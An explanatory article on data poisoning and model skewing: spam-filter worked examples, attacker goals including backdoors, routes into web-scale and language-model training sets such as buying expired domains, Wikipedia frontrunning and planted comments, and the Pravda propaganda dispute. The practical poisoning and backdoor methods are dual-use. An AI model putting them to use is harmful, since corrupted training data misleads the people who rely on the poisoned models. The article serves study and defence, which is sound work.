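# Data Poisoning and Model Skewing: How Injected Data Shifts a Model's Predictions and Creates Bias

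## What data poisoning is

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a machine-learning model learns to make errors an attacker wants. To build a spam filter, for example, an engineer collects many messages, labels each as spam or legitimate, and runs a program that finds a rule that fits these examples. Anyone who can add messages to the collection or change the labels can influence the rule.

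Security researchers have studied data poisoning for about twenty years. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, date the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Spam filtering is still a good example because outsiders supply nearly all of the filter's training data. Spammers and ordinary senders write the mail, and users, some of whom may be spammers, supply many of the labels.

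### How examples shape a model

Before a filter can process an email, software turns it into a list of numbers, for instance how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs. These numbers are the message's features, x. The correct answer is its label, y, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters θ, and it converts x into a prediction f(x; θ), here the probability that the message is spam. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is: close to zero if the filter gives a spam message 0.99, large if it gives the same message 0.01. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

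L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The finished filter sends a message to the spam folder if the message's score exceeds some threshold, say 0.5. The model's decision boundary is the line between inputs that score above the threshold and inputs that score below it.

That average doesn't take into account where an example came from, so a message that a spammer planted carries the same weight, 1/n, as one from an honest user. Suppose a spam filter looks only at the word "refund". Of 1,000 training messages containing the word, 900 are spam, so the predicted probability of spam with the lowest average loss (under either of the two most common loss functions) is 0.9, and mail about refunds goes to the spam folder. A spammer then gets another 1,000 messages containing "refund" into the training set, all labeled "legitimate". The training program still works correctly, but the best prediction is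 now 900/2,000, or 0.45, and the same mail reaches the inbox.

The amount of poisoned data is usually measured by the poisoning rate, the share of training data the attacker controls. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) writes this as n_p/(n_tr + n_p), the number of poisoned points divided by the total. If the spammer's 1,000 messages were added to 200,000 clean ones, the rate is about half a percent. Yet the spammer supplied half of all the messages containing the word "refund". A dataset can therefore have a low poisoning rate overall but a very high one in the part that matters to the attacker. The rate is also distinct from the absolute number of poisoned examples.

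Engineers train some models once, then test and release them with fixed parameters, so an attacker has to get poisoned data in before training ends. Many deployed systems instead keep learning after release, which is called continued learning. A filter might adjust its parameters after each user report, retrain each night on the latest mail, or learn one task at a time, first email, then text messages, then website comments. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of the field's first two decades, observe that systems which keep retraining on logs, telemetry and user feedback give attackers repeated opportunities to corrupt the data. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from an open software-security community, points out that data collected from a running system also needs protection there, outside the development environment where engineers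 normally guard it.

A mathematical description of an attacker who poisons task-by-task learning has to include time. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes the attacker with two quantities, K and M. K is the number of tasks the attacker can poison, which has no counterpart in one-off training. An attack counts as infrequent if K stays bounded however long the learning goes on. M caps the expected squared size of the alteration to any one task's data. The paper also considers whether the attacker pushes the data consistently in one direction or scatters it more widely.

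### What the attacker wants

A spammer might want to make the filter useless. Indiscriminate poisoning does this by raising a model's overall error. Vassilev and colleagues call it availability poisoning because its victims lose the use of the system. In the 2008 attack, Nelson and co-workers composed spam containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages came to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, and so threw out legitimate mail.

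More often, a spammer probably wants the filter to work normally except where it hurts the spammer's business. Targeted poisoning causes errors on chosen inputs, such as a particular fake invoice sent to a particular company, while maintaining overall accuracy. In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker targets a whole group defined by shared features, such as mail from small firms in one country. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the group's size. When the inputs describe people, such errors amount to bias against them.

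A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a spammer could teach a filter that any message with a certain odd phrase is legitimate, then put the phrase in every message of the next campaign. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. This requirement is easier for a spammer to meet because the spammer already writes the later inputs.

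Some of these attacks are much easier for a model's owner to notice than others. In a small experiment, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 small images, of handwritten digits in one series and of clothing in another. Some runs gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. With 20% of the digit labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear model, fell from 90.05% to 83.00%, while that of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell only from 94.75% to 94.00%. Other runs planted a backdoor by stamping a white square of three by three pixels on some images and labelling them "0". With 5% of the digits poisoned, logistic regression scored 90.10% on clean test images, no worse than before, but classified 98.56% of the test images bearing the square as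 "0". Across all models and poisoning rates, the backdoor worked at least 96.67% of the time. An engineer watching test accuracy would have noticed the wrong labels in the linear models but missed the backdoor in nearly all cases. The experiment provides little evidence about how few examples an attacker needs, because the models are old-fashioned and the lowest rate tested, 5%, is high for a large dataset.

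The names for these goals vary. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, treats indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning as separate categories, as does most research. OWASP lists only "sabotage" and "targeted" poisoning, and uses "backdoor" as another name for targeted poisoning. The distinction between targeted and backdoor poisoning matters because a targeted attack without a trigger works on an input the attacker does not have to alter, such as somebody else's email.

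### What the attacker knows and can do

Research papers often assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker has full knowledge. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the value of every parameter at each step of training. No spammer knows all that, but researchers assume it out of caution, because a defence that survives the best-informed attacker should survive the others. In the black-box setting, the spammer has an ordinary account, sends messages to it and sees which folder they land in. In grey-box cases, the spammer has partial knowledge, and might know that the filter counts words but not how much weight it gives each one.

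An attacker with only partial knowledge of a model can collect similar data, train a substitute model on it, design the poison against the substitute, and hope that it also works on the real one. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* classifies this method as a black-box attack, while Vassilev and colleagues call it grey-box, so it helps to check what a paper assumes the attacker knows rather than rely on its label. Attacks on models that keep learning may require even less knowledge. In *Catastrophic Learning* (2026), the attacker must know that the model keeps learning, as well as one batch of the data it learns and one label from another batch.

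When poisoning the data, the attacker must already know what the later input will look like, because poison built to get a specific message through the filter is not expected to work for a different message.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they modify only labels, only inputs, or both, which includes inventing whole examples. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* expresses the same division mathematically by letting the attacker change an example's features by at most ε and its label by at most ν. When ε = 0, the attack is label flipping, which gives training examples wrong labels without changing their features. When ν = 0, it is clean-label poisoning, in which the labels look correct to a human checker. A stronger attacker can replace up to a fixed number of examples with anything.

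A spammer can usually write messages but not choose their labels. Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker doesn't control the labels, fits that situation. Vassilev and colleagues consider it a realistic threat in malware detection because attackers can similarly submit files to the platforms that collect samples, and antivirus tools then label them. Not controlling the labels limits the attacker, but it also makes the poisoning harder to detect. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, observes that a clean-label example passes a check that would immediately expose a flipped label. Nelson's attack already had this property in a crude form, because the word-stuffed messages really were spam.

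When a spam filter learns from user feedback, a "not spam" button gives every account holder some control over the labels. A spammer who sends messages to accounts they own controls both the features and the labels of those messages, without breaking into any system.

### What poisoning is not

Spammers were adding innocent words to their messages before anyone poisoned a filter. Tekeste and colleagues trace these "good word" attacks to work by Lowd and Meek in the mid-2000s. The extra words lower a message's score enough to get it past a trained filter, without changing the filter's parameters. This is called evasion, or the use of adversarial inputs. Nelson's messages contained the same sort of words, but they changed the filter through training and so affected how it classified other people's mail. An attack is poisoning if the message, or a label attached to it, changes a model that learns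 from it, so the text alone isn't enough to tell the two attacks apart. If a filter retrains on delivered mail and treats unreported messages as legitimate, a successful evasion can become poisoning the next time it retrains.

An attacker might also alter the model's parameters directly instead of the data, by breaking into the server that stores them or by supplying a ready-made model that has already been altered. This is usually called model poisoning, while data poisoning, strictly defined, works only through the training examples. Model poisoning is a particular concern in federated learning, where many devices train locally and send their parameter updates to a central server. These terms are also used loosely. OWASP puts data poisoning under the heading of "broad model poisoning", and some attacks have the same result whether the attacker changes the data or the parameters.

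Honest mistakes can do similar damage. People press "report spam" on newsletters they signed up for, and hired labellers make errors when they get tired. This label noise is untargeted, whereas an attacker can choose which labels to falsify. An attack that flips labels at random, as in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, is statistically just like heavy noise. Vassilev and colleagues remark that plain label flipping may need a large share of the data to do general damage. Experiments with random errors therefore probably understate what a selective attacker could achieve at the same rate.

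Concept drift is harder to separate from poisoning. It is a real change over time in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, with no attacker involved. Suppose a tax office starts sending refund notices by email. "Refund" becomes a much weaker sign of spam, and a good filter should adjust. As with the planted messages in the earlier example, the data contains a rising number of legitimate-looking emails with the word in them. The need to follow drift also gives attackers a chance to poison the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors in industrial plants that operators retrain on operating data because the readings of a healthy plant shift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later.

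### Two uses of "model skewing"

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, a blog post drawing on anti-abuse work at Google, divides data poisoning into two types. In model skewing, attackers pollute the training data to shift the learned boundary between good and bad inputs in their favour, so that the model accepts their own material. The post's main example is spammers who reported spam to Gmail as legitimate. In feedback weaponization, attackers abuse reports or ratings so that a system penalises legitimate users or content.

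Five years later, the term was more widely used but less precise. OWASP's draft list of the ten main security risks of machine learning (2023) has separate entries for model skewing and data poisoning. It defines skewing as manipulating "the distribution of the training data" to make a model behave undesirably, and poisoning as manipulating the training data to the same end. Since adding or changing examples nearly always changes their distribution, the two definitions barely differ. The skewing entry's example is more specific. A loan applicant feeds false records into a lender's feedback system, indicating that the lender approved high-risk applicants in the past. The lender then updates its model on these records, which improves the applicant's chances. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) also describes model skewing as an abuse of the feedback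 process.

From here on, model skewing means moving a deployed model's decisions in the attacker's favour by feeding it data on which it will retrain, as Bursztein's spammers and the loan applicant both do. A spammer who plants mislabelled messages in a public collection before a filter is first trained on it has poisoned the data but not skewed the model, because the filter was not yet deployed. A spammer who repeatedly marks spam as legitimate in a filter that retrains on those marks is doing both.

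## How attackers get data into an initial training set

Before a spam filter is first trained, a spammer can poison it only by getting examples into a dataset that someone else assembles. Researchers long assumed that an attacker could alter some share of the data and studied the effects, without examining how the attacker would gain that access. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten large public datasets and found that an outsider could inexpensively get data into all of them.

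### Datasets distributed as lists of links

Many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption, and anyone who wants to train on it downloads the images from the original sites. Maintainers share addresses because storing so many images is expensive and because copyright or privacy may prevent them from sharing the images themselves. The list stays fixed, but whoever owns an address can change what it serves. Carlini and colleagues call this weakness split-view poisoning because a later user may download a different image from the one the maintainer saw.

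The attacker has to control some of the addresses, and may be able to buy them. Website owners lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name. From the prices of expired domains, the researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The same amount would have bought the same share of COYO-700M, a similar dataset, which was vulnerable on the day it was released because collecting it took nearly a year and some of the domains had already lapsed. To find out whether people still downloaded the images in these datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

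An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, so they have to find image addresses whose captions already suit the attack. This is a minor obstacle. The researchers picked suitable captions whose images sat on domains costing $1,000 in total, then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They trained an image-recognition model on the copy, and in 60% of cases it put the targeted image in the class they had chosen.

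The defense against this attack is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image, and the download program discards any image that no longer matches. By 2024, six of the ten datasets had published hashes, and Carlini and colleagues had added an option to check them to the most popular download program. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version had no hashes. Checking hashes also discards a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. One of the datasets listed 3.3 million images in 2018. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who turns the check on would lose more than 60% of the available images, which is a good reason to leave it off.

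The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack by searching two of the datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the list came out. They found no malicious case.

### Pages that a crawler copies

Other datasets include the text itself, copied at a particular moment. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and many language models learn from them. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever is on the page when the copying program reaches it, even if an editor removes it a minute later. An attacker who knows when the program will copy an article can therefore poison the snapshot by controlling the article only briefly, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

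Wikipedia's program copied articles in a fixed order on published dates, so the researchers could usually predict when it would copy a given article to within about half an hour. They combined these predictions with records of how fast editors had undone past edits, and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English Wikipedia. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits, and the estimate leaves out the bans and rate limits a real attacker would face, so it is probably too high for a mass attack. They proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors' corrections come in. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

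Most of the text that language models learn from comes from ordinary web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, is the main source for many training sets. Anyone with a website can publish text for its crawler to collect, but an attacker can reach many more pages by commenting on other people's sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. When they replaced those comments with their own text in a simulation, 71.9% of the replacements survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the filters of one public training set. Multiplied together, these rates suggest that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry an attacker's comment into that training set.

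At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set, enough to plant a backdoor in experiments, would have to try roughly 190,000 pages and comment on the 6,000 or so that have comment sections. Automated commenting programs can do that. However, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, and some of the pages they counted may have moderators or spam protection that would stop an attacker. Advertisements, another way to place text on other people's pages, failed completely because crawlers don't include their content in the text they save.

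### Malware samples and hired labellers

Many malware detectors are trained on files from shared repositories, where an attacker can upload files but doesn't control the labels, which usually come from antivirus scanners. Requiring several scanners to agree makes it hard to get a malicious file into the training set labeled as harmless. But an attacker can upload harmless programs that share some unusual feature with the malware they plan to release later. The scanners label these files correctly, and the detector may learn to treat the feature as a sign of safety. Agreement between scanners can't prevent this, so the developer has to be selective about which uploads to train on, for instance by limiting how many files come from one source.

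A dishonest hired labeller controls labels but not inputs. The usual check is to give each item to several people. Suppose three randomly chosen workers label each image and the majority label is used. If 5% of the workers are conspiring and the others make no mistakes, the conspirators have a majority on 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ of the images, or about 0.7%. With one worker per image, they would control 5%. This protection can fail if one person has many accounts and outvotes the honest workers. Employers also mix in test questions with known answers. These catch careless workers better than attackers, who can label everything correctly except the few kinds of item they are targeting.

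### Poison Fountain

Some people now poison training data openly. Poison Fountain, which started around the start of 2026, asks website owners to serve faulty text and code to AI companies' crawlers. According to Futurism, the project promises a "practically endless stream of poisoned training data". SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* traces the idea to research on how little malicious data an attack needs.

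Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, checked 322 of the project's documents by hand and found false facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 68% of them. They also ran the project's code through the public filters of StarCoder2, a training pipeline for code models, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the hosting site GitHub. The filters test whether a file looks like normal code, which the errors don't affect. Three public text pipelines kept only 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the project's text. They rejected the rest mainly because its format resembles technical documentation, rather than because of its errors.

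Getting crawlers to collect the material is harder. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from the developer's own address. Zhang and colleagues also found no record in Common Crawl of a site where someone else had installed the service. The code used to train StarCoder2 comes from software repositories, not web pages, so someone would have to upload the faulty code there before the 93.6% figure mattered. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more, but the companies don't publish what they store.

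Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, so their results don't show whether it does any damage. The research on small amounts of poison also supports the organisers less than it might seem to. In the experiments where 250 documents were enough, every poisoned document taught the model the same association between a trigger and a behaviour, but Poison Fountain generates new errors for each request. Errors that don't all push the model the same way are more like label noise, which a model can usually tolerate in fair amounts.

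### False pages that a chatbot retrieves

Many chatbots search the web before answering. The software adds text from the pages it finds to the user's question, and the model writes an answer based on both. A false page can mislead a chatbot this way without changing the model's parameters, and its influence ends once the search no longer returns it. This is not data poisoning as defined here. Poisoned training data changes the parameters, so its effect remains after the page is gone and can appear even when search is switched off.

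People often confuse poisoning a model's training data with planting false pages that the model finds through search. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by Schneier, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app was repeating it. Developers take much longer than that to train and release a new model, so Gemini almost certainly found the page through search. Search probably also explains a case in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), in which groups spreading false stories got an AI search summary to report that the US president had died of rabies.

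Retrieved pages can also shift answers on serious subjects. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which giving a model articles from a country's state media moved its answers on territorial disputes toward that country's claims. Articles in English, written for foreign readers, had the strongest effect.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

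The best-known accusation of planting propaganda for chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, cites counts of more than 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, inferred that the network was aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, and warned of "LLM grooming" (LLM means large language model).

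In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from a Russian disinformation network and reported that they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its title, but quotes NewsGuard as saying the network infiltrated chatbots' "retrieved data".

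A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025, its researchers repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions from two cities and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Nearly all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about stories that hardly anyone else had covered. The researchers therefore blamed "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources are scarce, rather than grooming. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

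The criticisms of NewsGuard's method are reasonable, and the researchers who reported the lower figure explained more fully how they got it. But 13 questions are too few to establish a general rate, and the argument from data voids doesn't rule out grooming. The researchers expected successful grooming to show up across all kinds of question. But an attacker's influence depends on their share of the relevant examples, as with the planted "refund" emails, and that share is largest in data voids, where nobody else writes about the subject. A network that floods the web would therefore have most influence there, whether through training or search. The citations suggest that the models used search, since they link to live pages. Neither study separated what the models had learned in training from what they retrieved online, so neither shows that the Pravda network has changed any model's parameters.

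There is better evidence that propaganda can affect a model through training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of a public training set with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long shared passages in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained Llama 2, an openly available model, on 6,400 more documents, all scripted articles. Its answers to political questions in Chinese became more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. Because this training was concentrated and the original model had been trained on little Chinese text, the same articles scattered through a full training set would probably have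 less effect. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on existing models has been unintentional, in which case it isn't poisoning, though it works in the same way.

Graf and colleagues tested deliberate insertion from the start of training by mixing in short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Poisoning 0.01% of its training text raised the rate at which it preferred the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.2%. Most of the effect disappeared after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The poisoned model then scored 54.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean one.

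Developers can try to block propaganda by its source. The training data for *TildeOpen LLM* excludes websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. But text spreads beyond the sites that first publish it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users add to other people's posts. Of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media, only 12% came from a known government or news site, so a list of banned sites would have missed most of them.

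## How added examples move a decision boundary

Suppose a spam filter scores each email, with higher scores for messages that look more like spam. Legitimate mail scores 2 on average and spam scores 8. Within each class, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two thirds of the messages fall within 1.5 of their class's average. The filter learns from 1,000 messages of each class. It averages the scores in each class and sets its threshold midway between the two averages, at 5. It lets through the 2.3% of spam that scores below 5 and blocks the 2.3% of legitimate mail that scores above it.

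A spammer now adds 100 messages that score 8 but are labelled "legitimate". The average score of mail labelled legitimate rises to (1,000 × 2 + 100 × 8)/1,100, or about 2.55, which moves the threshold to 5.27. The filter now lets through 3.5% of spam, about 50% more than before. With 400 added messages, the threshold would be 5.86 and 7.7% of spam would get through. These shifts come from a single round of training, and if the filter keeps learning, the spammer can add more messages in later rounds.

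The filter's owner could easily miss the smaller attack because the higher threshold also blocks less legitimate mail, 1.5% instead of 2.3%. If half of the test messages are spam, the overall error rises only from 2.3% to 2.5%. Even the 400-message attack raises it only to 4.1%. Moving a boundary in one direction mostly exchanges one kind of error for another, which helps a spammer but is an inefficient way to make a filter useless.

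How far the boundary moves also depends on how the filter learns. If a filter averages scores, each message shifts the average in proportion to its distance from it. If the scoring system allowed it, a single message labelled legitimate with a score of 548 would move the threshold as far as 100 messages that score 8. Another filter might use whichever threshold makes the fewest mistakes on the training messages. Its threshold would stay at 5 with the 100 planted messages, and even with the 400, because a threshold high enough to classify them as legitimate would also let through half of the real spam. At about 455 planted messages, the higher threshold would make fewer mistakes overall, so the threshold would jump to just above 8. Most training programs behave more like the averaging filter, because they minimise a loss that grows with how wrong a prediction is.

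### Estimating the effect of one example

To find out exactly what one message does to a model, an engineer can train the model with and without it, but doing this for thousands of messages is slow. Statisticians worked out a shortcut around 1980, the influence function, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. For one added example z, it estimates the change in the parameters as

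θ_new − θ̂ ≈ −(1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

Here θ̂ denotes the parameters the model learned without z, and n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) lists how fast the loss on z would rise if each parameter increased slightly. The minus sign means the parameters move the other way, so the model fits z better. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss on the existing data curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the change smaller in directions where that loss curves sharply.

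The average score of legitimate mail can serve as a model with one parameter, m, and a loss of ½(x − m)² for a message with score x. When m is 2 and a planted message scores 8, the gradient is −6 and the curvature is 1. The formula gives a change of 6/1,000, so the average rises by 0.006 and the threshold by 0.003. For 100 planted messages, multiplying by 100 gives a threshold shift of 0.30, close to the true 0.27. For 400, the same method gives 1.2, well above the true 0.86. The estimate is too high because each planted message raises the average, so the next one raises it less, but the multiplication gives every message the same effect as the first.

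Koh and Liang describe the Hessian of a model with many parameters as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If thousands of training messages contain the word "refund", changing that word's weight makes the filter worse on many of them, so one more message barely moves it. One more message can move the weight of a rare word much further, because few other messages contain it. An attacker therefore has the most influence where honest data is scarce, as in a data void.

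How far an added example moves the boundary also depends on its gradient. In logistic regression, the size of that gradient depends on the probability the model gives to the label opposite the one the example was given. A message pulls at only a hundredth of full strength if the filter is already 99% sure of its given label, but at nearly full strength if the filter is 99% sure of the opposite label. Mislabelled examples far from the boundary are therefore powerful, but they are also the easiest for a defender to spot as outliers.

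Multiplying the parameter change by the gradient of the loss on any test message gives a rough estimate of how much the added example raises or lowers that loss. To check such estimates, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, they retrained the model without that image. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

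That test suited the method, whose formula assumes that training has found the lowest possible loss and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Deep neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that the curvature can be negative away from the minimum. The estimate then no longer has a clear meaning. Koh and Liang still found the estimates informative for an image-recognition network, but the title of a later paper, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), is less favourable.

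### Choosing the most damaging examples

An attacker who can add only a few examples wants the most harmful ones. The attacker can't set the model's parameters, only choose data, knowing that the learner will then fit it. Researchers write this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

choose P to maximise L_val(θ*), where θ* minimises the training loss on D ∪ P

D is the clean training data, P is the set of planted examples, and θ* denotes the parameters learned from both. L_val is the loss on a separate set of clean examples, which the attacker uses to measure the damage. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* uses this two-level form as a common framework for poisoning attacks. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) compare it to a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader moves first and a follower responds.

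A spammer who wants to raise the averaging filter's threshold as far as possible can give every planted message the highest score allowed. Usually the best examples to plant are much harder to find. Changing a planted example affects L_val only through the trained parameters, so the attacker has to calculate how those parameters would change. Some attacks skip this calculation and look for examples that the model fits badly. That is quicker, but an example with a high loss doesn't necessarily cause errors on other data.

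*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to calculate in full how an added example moves the boundary of a support vector machine, a widely used classifier. A support vector machine draws its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes, with a penalty for each point that falls inside the gap or on the wrong side. Points well inside their own class have no effect on the boundary, so an attacker has to plant a point that the machine can't easily fit.

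The attack starts with a copy of a real image under the wrong label, for example a 7 labelled "1". The attacker trains the machine with this image included and calculates which small change to its pixels would most increase the loss on the validation images. This is possible because the boundary shifts smoothly as the planted image changes, as long as the same training points remain at the edge of the gap. The attacker then updates the image:

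x_new = x_old + t · u

Here x is the list of pixel values, u is the direction in which the validation loss rises fastest, and t is a small fixed step size. The attacker retrains the model after each step and stops when another step would barely raise the loss. The result may not be the most damaging image possible, because the loss has many local peaks and the procedure climbs only the nearest one.

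Biggio and colleagues tried this on three pairs of MNIST digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. They trained each machine on 100 images, used another 500 to guide the attack, and measured the error on about 2,000 test images of each digit. In the runs they present, one planted image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Most of the increase came from the pixel changes, and the wrong label alone raised the error much less. The changes also made the image look more like its false label, as when the foot of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1.

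These figures are striking partly because the training sets were so small that one image made up 1% of the data. The results also varied a lot from run to run. Lu and colleagues later ran this attack and a newer one against training sets of increasing size, always adding three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. Both attacks did less damage as the sets grew. Biggio and colleagues' experiment shows that a carefully designed example can do far more harm than a random error, but one image would not do comparable damage to a classifier trained on tens of thousands of images.

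### What limits the damage

The message could score 548 only because the filter had no upper limit on scores. Real inputs usually have limits, such as the darkest and lightest values a pixel can take. Biggio and colleagues had to impose a limit for linear machines, because the damage otherwise kept growing as the planted point moved further away.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, proved how much such limits help. For a linear classifier, even the best possible attack can't raise the error above

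L_clean + ε · ℓ_max

L_clean is the average loss of the unpoisoned model on clean data, ε is the number of poisoned examples per clean example, and ℓ_max is at most the loss on a point as far on the wrong side of the boundary as the permitted range allows. The learner could always keep the boundary it would have drawn from clean data alone, which would give a total loss no higher than the sum above. Training picks the boundary with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned model's total loss can't exceed that sum either. With the usual loss functions, the error rate is never higher than the loss.

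If L_clean is 0.05, ε is 0.03 and ℓ_max is 5, the error can't exceed 20%. If ℓ_max is 50, the formula gives a limit of 155%, which offers no protection. Filtering outliers helps partly because it shrinks the range in which an attacker can place points.

The damage also depends on how far apart the classes are and how compact each one is. If the scores in the worked example had a standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 1.5, the 400 planted messages would move the threshold just as far, to 5.86. But only 0.2% of spam would get through instead of 7.7%, because few spam messages would score below the threshold.

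Suya and colleagues also worked out the best possible attack on two classes with bell-curve scores, for a simplified linear learner. The attacker places all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. If this moves the boundary a distance s from the midpoint, the overall error is

½ · Φ((−d + 2s)/2σ) + ½ · Φ((−d − 2s)/2σ)

where d is the distance between the class averages, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. With the spam filter's values, d = 6, σ = 1.5 and s = 0.27, this comes to the 2.5% calculated earlier. But if the poison is extreme and plentiful enough, the learner reverses its rule and starts treating high scores as legitimate. The error then jumps to Φ(d/2σ), or 97.7% for these values. Reversing the rule is harder when the classes are far apart, because the reversed rule fits the clean data so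 badly.

To see whether the same factors matter in practice, the researchers attacked linear support vector machines on several standard datasets. They added three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones and recorded the result of the most damaging attack. "Separation" in the table is the distance between the class averages, measured along the direction the classifier uses to tell the classes apart.

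| Dataset | Error before attack | Increase, in percentage points | Separation ÷ standard deviation | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
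| Enron (spam and legitimate email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline messages | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

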